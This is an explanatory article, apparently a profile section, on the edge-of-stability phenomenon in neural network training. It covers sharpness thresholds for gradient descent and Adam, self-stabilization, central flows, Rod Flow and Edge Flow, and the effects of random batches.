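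For networks like this one, any practical learning rate leads to the edge of stability. A learning rate that stayed stable all the way along the smooth path would have to be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, training took 329 steps. Measured as the number of steps times η, the fast run covered a distance of about 53, compared with 14.9 for the smooth path. But its steps were nearly 180 times larger, so it needed only about one-fiftieth as many.

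### Conflicts with theory, and earlier sightings

Many proofs that gradient descent converges assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η, which guarantees that every step lowers the loss. At the edge of stability, neither the assumption nor the guarantee holds. The local quadratic approximation of the loss also stops being useful. Cohen and colleagues switched from the real loss to this approximation partway through training and compared the result with a run that kept using the real loss. The two runs nearly coincided when the switch came before the edge of stability, but when it came after, the quadratic run quickly diverged.

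A common rule of thumb sets the learning rate to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which maximises the guaranteed decrease in the loss. Because sharpness keeps rising, the steps keep shrinking. In a direct test, the rule performed worse than a fixed learning rate of 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the fixed rate often made the loss go up.

Others had seen parts of this before. Lei Wu and colleagues reported in 2018 that full-batch gradient descent ended up at solutions with sharpness close to 2/η, although stability required only that sharpness be below that value. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues found in 2019 that sharpness rises early in SGD training and peaks at a lower value when the learning rate is large or the batches are small. In 2020 they conjectured that it keeps rising as long as training is stable. With full batches, their stability condition reduces to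 sharpness below 2/η, so Cohen's group credits them with conjecturing the edge of stability. But Jastrzębski's group had run no full-batch experiments, and the pattern is much harder to see in SGD.

The 2021 paper reports exceptions. One is that sharpness tends to fall near the end of training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The Hessian depends on how sensitive the network's output is to its weights and on the curvature of the loss as a function of that output. The sensitivity keeps growing. With two classes, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This drops from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, which lowers the sharpness once the network is confident.

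Sharpness also rises less in wide or shallow networks and on small datasets. Theory predicts no rise in the limit of infinite width under one standard scaling of the weights. A stable learning rate may be reasonable for such problems.

SGD is the most important exception because so many people use it. Large batches give nearly the full-batch behaviour, but smaller batches keep the sharpness lower, at a level the 2021 paper could not predict. In one run with batches of eight images, the sharpness fell during most of training. Adversarial training, the defence from Cohen's earlier field, is another exception. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports that sharpness first rises and then oscillates with a downward trend.

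### Adam and the preconditioned sharpness

Most large networks are trained with Adam or a similar adaptive optimizer, which rescales its steps using past gradients. Cohen began studying these algorithms as a student researcher at Google.

 

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that Adam has its own version of the threshold.

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's step by the square root of that average. Its stability depends on the preconditioned sharpness, a measure of curvature equal to the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H, where P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors (the preconditioner) and H is the Hessian.

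Adam also replaces the current gradient with a running average m. At each step it multiplies the old average by β₁ and adds 1 − β₁ times the new gradient. At the threshold, the weights swing from side to side by a constant amount, so the gradient alternates between g and −g, and m alternates in the same way. This requires

m = −β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, so m = g(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁).

Averaging cancels most of the alternating gradient, which has the same effect on the swings as a smaller learning rate. The threshold rises from 2/η to

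(2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁).

At the usual setting β₁ = 0.9, the second factor is 19 and the threshold is 38/η.

This derivation treats P as fixed, but Adam changes it at every step, so the formula might not have described the real algorithm. It did in full-batch training, where the preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there, and the threshold moved as predicted when the researchers changed β₁. With seven other adaptive optimizers, the preconditioned sharpness settled near each optimizer's own threshold. One exception was Adam at extremely small learning rates, where it sometimes stopped rising before it reached the threshold. It also stayed lower with small batches, as ordinary sharpness does in SGD.

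Plain gradient descent can stay stable only by avoiding regions where the curvature is too high. Adam can also stay stable by changing its preconditioner, P. At a small learning rate, Cohen and colleagues observed a repeating cycle. The preconditioned sharpness crosses the threshold, the weights start to oscillate, and the oscillations produce large gradients. These raise the running average of squared gradients, so P grows and the preconditioned sharpness falls back below the threshold. The raw sharpness has not fallen, and it keeps rising until the next crossing.

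At larger learning rates, Adam more often escaped the instability by moving to a flatter region, as gradient descent does. It ended at sharper solutions when the learning rate was small or when β₂, which sets how slowly P adapts, was low. Gradient descent with momentum can also reach sharp solutions at small enough learning rates, but Adam's solutions were generally much sharper for the same training time.

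### Does low sharpness explain generalization?

Many researchers had supposed that networks with low sharpness do better on new data. The intuition is that if the loss barely changes when the weights move a little, the solution does not depend on accidents of the training set. Large learning rates lower sharpness and often improve test accuracy, which seemed to fit this view.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, separated the learning rate's effect on sharpness from its effect on test accuracy. They trained a VGG network without batch normalization, a common method of rescaling a network's internal values, until it classified 99% of its training images correctly. With batches of 100 images, larger learning rates lowered sharpness and raised test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, they still lowered sharpness, but beyond some point test accuracy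 stopped improving. Sharpness-aware minimization, an algorithm designed to find flat solutions, followed the same pattern. With large batches, it produced flatter networks that were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate.

Other changes also broke the link between sharpness and accuracy. Raising the learning rate and batch size together lowered sharpness without changing accuracy. Very heavy dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered both sharpness and accuracy. Batch normalization improved accuracy at large learning rates but left sharpness about the same.

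These results make it hard to argue that low sharpness causes good generalization. The two could still be correlated in some settings, and the results concern only the top eigenvalue, not other measures of flatness. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) finds an association between test performance and an upper bound on that eigenvalue, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. The eigenvalue has also done poorly as a practical guide. In one test in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025), choosing the weights with the lowest top eigenvalue gave 55.4% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for another criterion.

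### Self-stabilization

The 2021 experiments did not explain why gradient descent does not diverge at the edge of stability. In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) attributed this to the third-order term in the Taylor expansion of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. They thank Cohen for suggesting the name.

Take a point θ* where the sharpness S equals 2/η, and let u be the unit vector in the most curved direction. If the weights have swung a distance x along u, the gradient there is approximately

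∇L(θ* + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ*) + xSu + ½x²∇³L(u,u).

The last term contains ∇³L(u,u), the third derivatives of the loss applied twice to u, which measures how the curvature along u changes as the weights move. Because u is the direction of greatest curvature, rotating it slightly doesn't change the curvature to first order, so ∇³L(u,u) equals ∇S, the gradient of the sharpness. The last term is therefore ½x²∇S.

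Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so this term pushes the weights in the direction that lowers sharpness fastest. These pushes add up because x² keeps the same sign, while the term xSu changes sign with every swing.

Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Write α = −∇L·∇S for the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² for the strength of the opposing push. In a simplified setting, the whole process comes down to two equations:

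x_{t+1} ≈ −(1 + ηy_t)x_t

y_{t+1} ≈ y_t + η(α − ½βx_t²).

While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step. Once y is positive, the swings grow exponentially. When |x| passes √(2α/β), the sharpness starts to fall. The swings keep growing until y drops below zero, then shrink, and the cycle starts again. The equations have the same form as a classic predator-prey model. They balance at y = 0 and |x| = √(2α/β), and in the experiments training approached that balance after a few cycles.

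Meanwhile the weights progress normally in all other directions, so gradient descent stays close to a path that minimises the loss subject to S ≤ 2/η. The loss falls steadily along that path, and the swings add about x²/η to it, which explains the short-term increases. Cohen's later equations for the average path of training build on the same effect.

Damian and colleagues prove that their full equations track gradient descent for a limited number of steps, and they confirm the predictions on two small image networks and a small Transformer. The theorem assumes progressive sharpening, since it requires α to be positive, and it assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold. In real networks, several eigenvalues reach the threshold one after another, and the motion then looks much more chaotic.

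### Toy functions and bifurcations

A different approach is to pick a loss simple enough for an exact analysis. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, studied

L(x, y) = ¼(1 − x²y²)²,

which corresponds to a four-layer network with one unit per layer and matching pairs of weights. For positive weights, its minima form the curve xy = 1. The sharpness at a minimum is 2(x² + y²), so it ranges from 4 at x = y = 1 to arbitrarily large values. Gradient descent could in principle stop at any minimum flatter than 2/η. Zhu and colleagues prove that from a sizeable region of starting points it stops at one whose sharpness is below 2/η by at most 20η/3.

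The proof removes the alternation by following every second step, and shows that the weights settle onto a parabola ending just on the flat side of the threshold. It requires a learning rate below one eight-millionth, although simulations show the same behaviour at 0.2. It also covers only a local region of starting points, because elsewhere the outcome depends on the starting point in a fractal pattern. Kwangjun Ahn and colleagues proved convergence for a wider family of losses that depend only on the product xy, assuming that the loss is convex in that product and grows more slowly than a quadratic.

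Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, extends such results to losses with any number of weights. A bifurcation is a change in a system's long-run behaviour when some setting crosses a critical value. At η = 2/S, each step multiplies the error in the most curved direction by −1. Just beyond this point, a stable resting place can give way to a stable alternation between two points. For a loss f with one weight, this happens if

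3(f‴)² − f″f⁗ > 0

at the minimum. A parabola gives exactly zero. A symmetric loss that rises more slowly than a parabola satisfies the condition.

Large networks usually have a continuous surface of minima, so Gan splits the motion into two parts. The weights alternate across the surface and drift along it towards lower sharpness. Gan proves that gradient descent with η exactly 2/S converges to the surface from any starting point close enough to the chosen minimum. The theorem requires a many-weight version of the condition above, a single most curved direction, positive curvature in every direction leading off the surface, and sharpness that changes along the surface.

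The theorem also requires four continuous derivatives, which networks with the popular ReLU activation lack. Nobody has shown from first principles why trained networks should satisfy its main condition. Gan's result concerns the neighbourhood of a minimum, while Damian's self-stabilization equations cover the long stretch of training in which the loss is still high and gradient descent keeps pushing the sharpness up.

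### Why sharpness rises in the first place

There is no general explanation of that upward push, known as progressive sharpening. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), an overview that Cohen co-wrote, notes that other researchers have proved it occurs in deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear step between them. The overview still lists a quantitative explanation for realistic networks as an open problem.

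Results from later in 2026 have not closed the gap. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η, but only for a tiny classifier with carefully chosen starting weights. Earlier in the year, *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) traced one kind of sharpening to uneven noise in the labels. This effect is separate from the one Cohen's group found, and the theory does not produce an edge of stability.

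In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same small network with ten non-adaptive optimizers over a wide range of learning rates. After they adjusted for each optimizer's overall step size, the sharpness curves almost coincided until each run neared its own threshold. The shape of the curve changed with the architecture, which suggests that the cause of progressive sharpening lies in the network and its task rather than in the optimizer. At the lowest learning rates sharpness only fell, and Lee and Lee conclude that progressive sharpening does not always occur. But those runs may have been too short, because 200,000 very small steps cover only the beginning of the path, where sharpness often dipped in Cohen's networks too.

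## 2024 to 2026: equations for the average path of training

Self-stabilization explains why gradient descent does not diverge at the edge of stability, but it does not predict where the weights end up. The swings are highly sensitive to how they start even with one unstable direction, and with several they interact and often become chaotic. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) looked for an equation that describes the average path rather than the individual steps. They call it a central flow. Cohen wrote the paper with his PhD advisers, Talwalkar and Kolter, and with Alex Damian and Jason Lee, who had co-written the self-stabilization paper. Cohen and Damian contributed equally and flipped a coin for the order of their names.

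### One unstable direction

Write the weights at step t as

θ_t = θ̄_t + x_t u,

where θ̄_t is their average over nearby steps, u is the most curved direction and x_t is the current displacement along u. The gradient at θ_t is then approximately

∇L(θ̄_t) + x_t S u + ½x_t²∇S.

This is the same third-order expansion that explains self-stabilization. Now average it over many swings. The displacement x_t averages to zero, so the middle term disappears. Its square does not, so the last term stays. If v(t) is the average of x_t², or in other words the variance of the swings, the average path follows

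dθ/dt = −η[∇L(θ) + ½v(t)∇S(θ)],

with one unit of time per training step. The first term alone would be gradient flow. The second is a penalty that pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and wider swings make it stronger.

To find v(t), Cohen and his co-authors use the observation that sharpness stays near 2/η once it gets there. By the chain rule, sharpness along the path changes at the rate

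dS/dt = η⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ − ½ηv‖∇S‖²,

where the angle brackets denote a dot product. The first term is progressive sharpening, and the second is the reduction that the swings cause. They cancel for only one value of the variance:

v = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖².

Suppose η = 0.01, so the threshold is 200, and ⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ = 3 and ‖∇S‖² = 60,000. Ordinary descent then raises the sharpness by 0.03 per step. The formula gives v = 6/60,000 = 0.0001, so a typical swing is √v = 0.01, and swings of that size lower the sharpness by the same 0.03 per step. A displacement x adds x²/η to the loss, so the swings also raise the loss by v/η = 0.01 on average.

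This variance is the balance point of Damian's earlier predator-prey equations, but the new derivation reaches it without modelling the cycle of growing and shrinking swings. The derivation assumes that the swings are fast compared with everything else and takes the constant sharpness from experiments, so it is not a proof. Because the constant sharpness is an input, a flat sharpness curve is no evidence for the theory, as Cohen and Damian point out in *Part I* of the paper's companion website. The better evidence is that the formula predicts the measured variance of the swings and that the flow stays close to the real weights.

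### Sliding along the edge of the stable region

Substituting v into the flow gives

dθ/dt = −η[∇L − (⟨∇S, ∇L⟩/‖∇S‖²)∇S].

The bracket is the gradient with its component along ∇S removed. The flow follows gradient flow until it reaches the boundary of the stable region, which is the set of weights with sharpness at most 2/η. It then moves along the boundary, keeping only the part of gradient flow's motion that does not raise the sharpness.

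It also follows that the loss along the flow never rises. Its rate of change is

dL/dt = −η(‖∇L‖² − ⟨∇S, ∇L⟩²/‖∇S‖²),

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that the quantity in parentheses is not negative. With the numbers above, the subtracted part is 9/60,000 = 0.00015. If ‖∇L‖² were 0.001, staying in the stable region would make the loss fall 15% more slowly than it would under gradient flow from the same point.

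The jagged loss curve of gradient descent is therefore the sum of a smoothly falling loss and a contribution from the swings. Cohen and colleagues compare training to bouncing between the walls of a valley while moving along it. The loss is higher on the walls, where the weights are, than near the floor, where their average is. In practice, the loss at the average resembles the loss one gets by averaging recent weights or by reducing the learning rate at the end of training.

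The flow also separates two effects of the learning rate η. Raising η speeds up the motion but shrinks the stable region. For example, doubling it from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the highest permitted sharpness from 200 to 100. In full-batch training, the gain in speed usually outweighs the effect of the smaller stable region, as long as training doesn't diverge.

When several directions are unstable, a covariance matrix replaces the single variance v. It records the size of the swings in each direction and how they vary together. The matrix must keep every eigenvalue of the Hessian from passing 2/η, allow swings only in directions where the curvature equals 2/η, and contain no negative variances. Only one matrix meets these conditions, and a computer can find it by solving a convex problem at each moment. If ordinary descent starts to lower the sharpness by itself, the matrix drops to zero and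 the path leaves the boundary.

In one run with a vision transformer at η = 0.01, the first eigenvalue reached 200 around step 2,900 and the second around step 3,600. The flow needed no adjustment for either change. Later, with three directions unstable, the individual swings looked erratic, but the flow still predicted their average size in each direction.

### How RMSProp chooses its steps

RMSProp is Adam without the running average of gradients. Cohen and colleagues began with a simplified version that uses one step size for all the weights, which it computes by dividing η by the square root of a running average of the gradient's squared length. People often call such a step size "adaptive", but it was unclear what it adapts to.

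At the edge of stability, the step size averages 2/S, the largest value that is stable at the current sharpness S. The algorithm reaches this value without computing S, through the same feedback as in Adam, where oscillations enlarge the gradients and larger gradients shrink the steps.

η no longer appears in this formula. A larger η makes the swings wider, which strengthens the penalty on sharpness. This is its only direct effect on the average path. The stronger penalty often slows training at first, but over time it takes the weights to flatter regions, where the stable step is larger (0.02 at a sharpness of 100, compared with 0.01 at 200). Cohen and his co-authors call this "acceleration via regularization". To test it, they ran a flow that took steps of 2/S but had no penalty. This flow was ahead at first, but it then moved into sharper regions, where it could take only small steps,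 and fell behind.

Ordinary RMSProp has a separate step size for every weight, which complicates the analysis. The running averages usually settle, after a while, at values that depend only on the current weights. Cohen and colleagues observed this in their experiments and do not claim to know why it happens. They did prove what the settled step sizes are. Among all choices that keep training stable, they minimise

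(sum of 1/step size) + (1/η²) × (rate at which the loss would fall).

Minimising the first part makes the harmonic mean of the step sizes large, which is a sensible goal. The second part is strange, because minimising it slows training down. When the researchers compared the two rules along RMSProp's path, the rule with only the first part would have lowered the loss faster. The second part matters less as η grows.

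RMSProp thus uses information about curvature even though it computes only gradients. Cohen and colleagues think this explains why optimizers that compute the Hessian have failed to beat RMSProp and related optimizers over the past decade. The explanation is plausible, but their evidence comes from full-batch training, and the comparison that matters in practice uses small batches.

### Tests and limits

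The researchers tested six architectures, each with two loss functions. Three were image networks trained on part of CIFAR-10, and three were sequence models trained to sort short lists. For gradient descent and both versions of RMSProp, the researchers started the optimizer and its central flow from the same weights and measured how far apart they moved. The distance generally stayed small, and much smaller than the optimizer's distance to gradient flow or its equivalent for RMSProp. The central flow also matched the network's predictions on individual examples and the smoothed loss curve.

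These tests are demanding because the equations have no parameters to fit to the run. But the networks were small, because simulating a central flow means repeatedly finding the top eigenvectors of the Hessian and computing third derivatives, which takes too much computation for a large model. Cohen and colleagues expect the flow to hold at larger scales, since researchers have seen the edge of stability on ImageNet and in machine translation. Those observations support the general picture more than the flow's numerical accuracy.

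The central flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate rises. At very high rates, real training sometimes diverges partway through, but the central flow never does. The flow is also less accurate with cross-entropy loss than with squared error, partly because cross-entropy more often produces large spikes and curvature that a third-order expansion describes poorly. The flow's accuracy also declined as the researchers gradually changed a network's smooth activation function into ReLU.

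The flow treats the loss as a black box, so it does not show which layers cause sharpening or how lower sharpness changes what the network learns. The original version does not cover momentum or random batches. It also lacks a proof, which Cohen and Damian write in *Part I* would require assumptions about the loss that they would not know how to justify.

### Rod Flow and Edge Flow

Three papers in 2026 tried to recover some of the detail that central flow averages out. In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) treat two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod. They track the rod's midpoint and extent, and evaluate the gradient at both ends instead of expanding it around the midpoint. The vector between the ends flips sign at each step, which no smooth equation of this kind could follow, so they track the vector's product with itself, which does not flip.

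On a toy loss with two weights, Rod Flow followed gradient descent more closely than central flow did. Among neural networks, Rod Flow was the closer of the two on a convolutional network but somewhat further away on a fully connected network and a Transformer. Regis and Chewi started the comparison only after training had settled at the edge of stability, so it left out the turbulent period when training first gets there.

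Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, concentrated on that arrival. His model tracks the centre of the swings, their direction and their size x, which obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x,

where one training step takes η units of time. At η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 210, the swings grow by about 10% per step and need roughly 24 steps to become ten times as large. The sharpness keeps rising while they grow, so it overshoots 200, falls back and then oscillates with shrinking amplitude. Real training does the same, whereas central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 200 from the moment it arrives.

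Edge Flow also requires less computation, with a coarse simulation taking about three times as much as gradient descent. Marion used it to study the loss spikes that accompany the overshoot. On a small network trained on 400 images, he divided each step of the centre into eight smaller ones, and the spikes almost disappeared while the sharpness still settled near its threshold. This suggests that the spikes come from taking large steps around a sudden turn and are not essential to self-stabilization. He proposes taking smaller steps at the onset, or adding a little noise along the most curved direction so that the feedback starts sooner. No one has yet tested either remedy on a large model.

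Marion had noticed that Rod Flow failed to stabilise when it started before the edge of stability. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, traced this to the rod's extent, which mixed the alternating swings with the steady drift of the weights. Their new version tracks only the swings. It also needs a minimum swing size, because rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ keep the swings in a real run from shrinking to practically nothing during stable training. These errors help determine how soon the swings grow large enough to lower the sharpness.

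The November paper also explains how Rod Flow relates to central flow. It builds on work by Raphaël Berthier, who had rederived the central flow for gradient descent by separating three time scales. The swings change sign at every step, their size rises and falls over a longer cycle, and their centre drifts more slowly still. Rod Flow averages over only the sign changes, while central flow also averages over the longer cycle. A rod can point in only one direction at a time, so when two directions are unstable it turns back and forth between them. Regis and Chewi averaged the rod over 250 steps and compared the result with central flow's covariance matrix. The difference was 0.06, where 0 means identical, compared with 0.69 for a single step.

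They also derived central flows for momentum and for Adam, which removes one of the original limits. With Adam's usual settings, the flow kept the preconditioned sharpness at 38/η, the threshold found in 2022. For gradient descent, the new Rod Flow stayed three to four times closer to the real run than any other model on two of three small networks, and central flow was slightly better on the third. For Adam, central flow was only 10% to 40% further from the real run than Rod Flow. Rod Flow's extra detail matters for studying spikes and the onset of instability, but central flow seems to predict the long-run path almost as well. All these models still apply only to full-batch training, and Regis and Chewi leave to future work a proof that the models track it.

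### Training on random batches

Random batches add noise that moves the weights even when training is stable. In a talk in Lund, *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2026) summarised work by Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis on the resulting "stochastic sharpness gap". Random fluctuations penalise curvature as regular swings do. Because they are present before sharpness reaches 2/η, they can stop it from rising that far.

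A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the noise in the gradient along u has variance s² and does not depend on the weights. On a quadratic, the displacement then settles at a variance of

η²s² / (1 − (1 − ηS)²),

which grows without limit as S approaches 2/η. In the earlier example, a variance of 0.0001 was enough to cancel progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01 and s² = 0.19, the fluctuations reach that variance at a sharpness of 190, so the rise stops there and not at 200. A batch a quarter of the size has about four times the noise variance, and the rise stops at about 149. If s² is above 1, the penalty is stronger than progressive sharpening at every level and the sharpness falls. This may be what happened in the 2021 run with batches of eight images, although real noise changes during training and has a different size in each direction.

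A full central flow for random batches would be harder to derive. Cohen and colleagues are unsure whether any deterministic equation describes the path of the weights in that case. They suggest such an equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs. They also think full-batch theory may be enough for designing optimizers, because other researchers have found that the advantage of adaptive methods over SGD grows with the batch size.

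It is also unclear how much of this theory needs to go beyond quadratic approximations. In the 2021 experiments, replacing the loss with its local quadratic approximation at the edge of stability made training diverge. According to the central flow analysis, this happens because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so ∇S is zero and the swings cannot reduce the sharpness. Damian has since co-written *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) with Meterez, Nair and others. Such a defence need not conflict with the 2021 result, which concerned full-batch training. If noise keeps the sharpness low enough for the swings to stay bounded, a quadratic could describe a stretch of training well, though it could not explain what keeps the sharpness low.

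### What Cohen wants from the theory

Cohen compares deep learning today to alchemy and hopes to make it a proper branch of engineering. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which he wrote with 13 others, argues for the claim in its title. He does not appear to have published any statement of his own on AI risk or governance.

At Lund in May 2026, Cohen discussed whether the theory suggests a better training algorithm. He said this was not the immediate goal, because a lack of understanding currently limits the design of practical algorithms. He said someone might use the theory within a month, or it might take years. The RMSProp analysis offers one specific lead, a term that slows training, but nobody has yet used it to build a faster optimizer for ordinary training with random batches.
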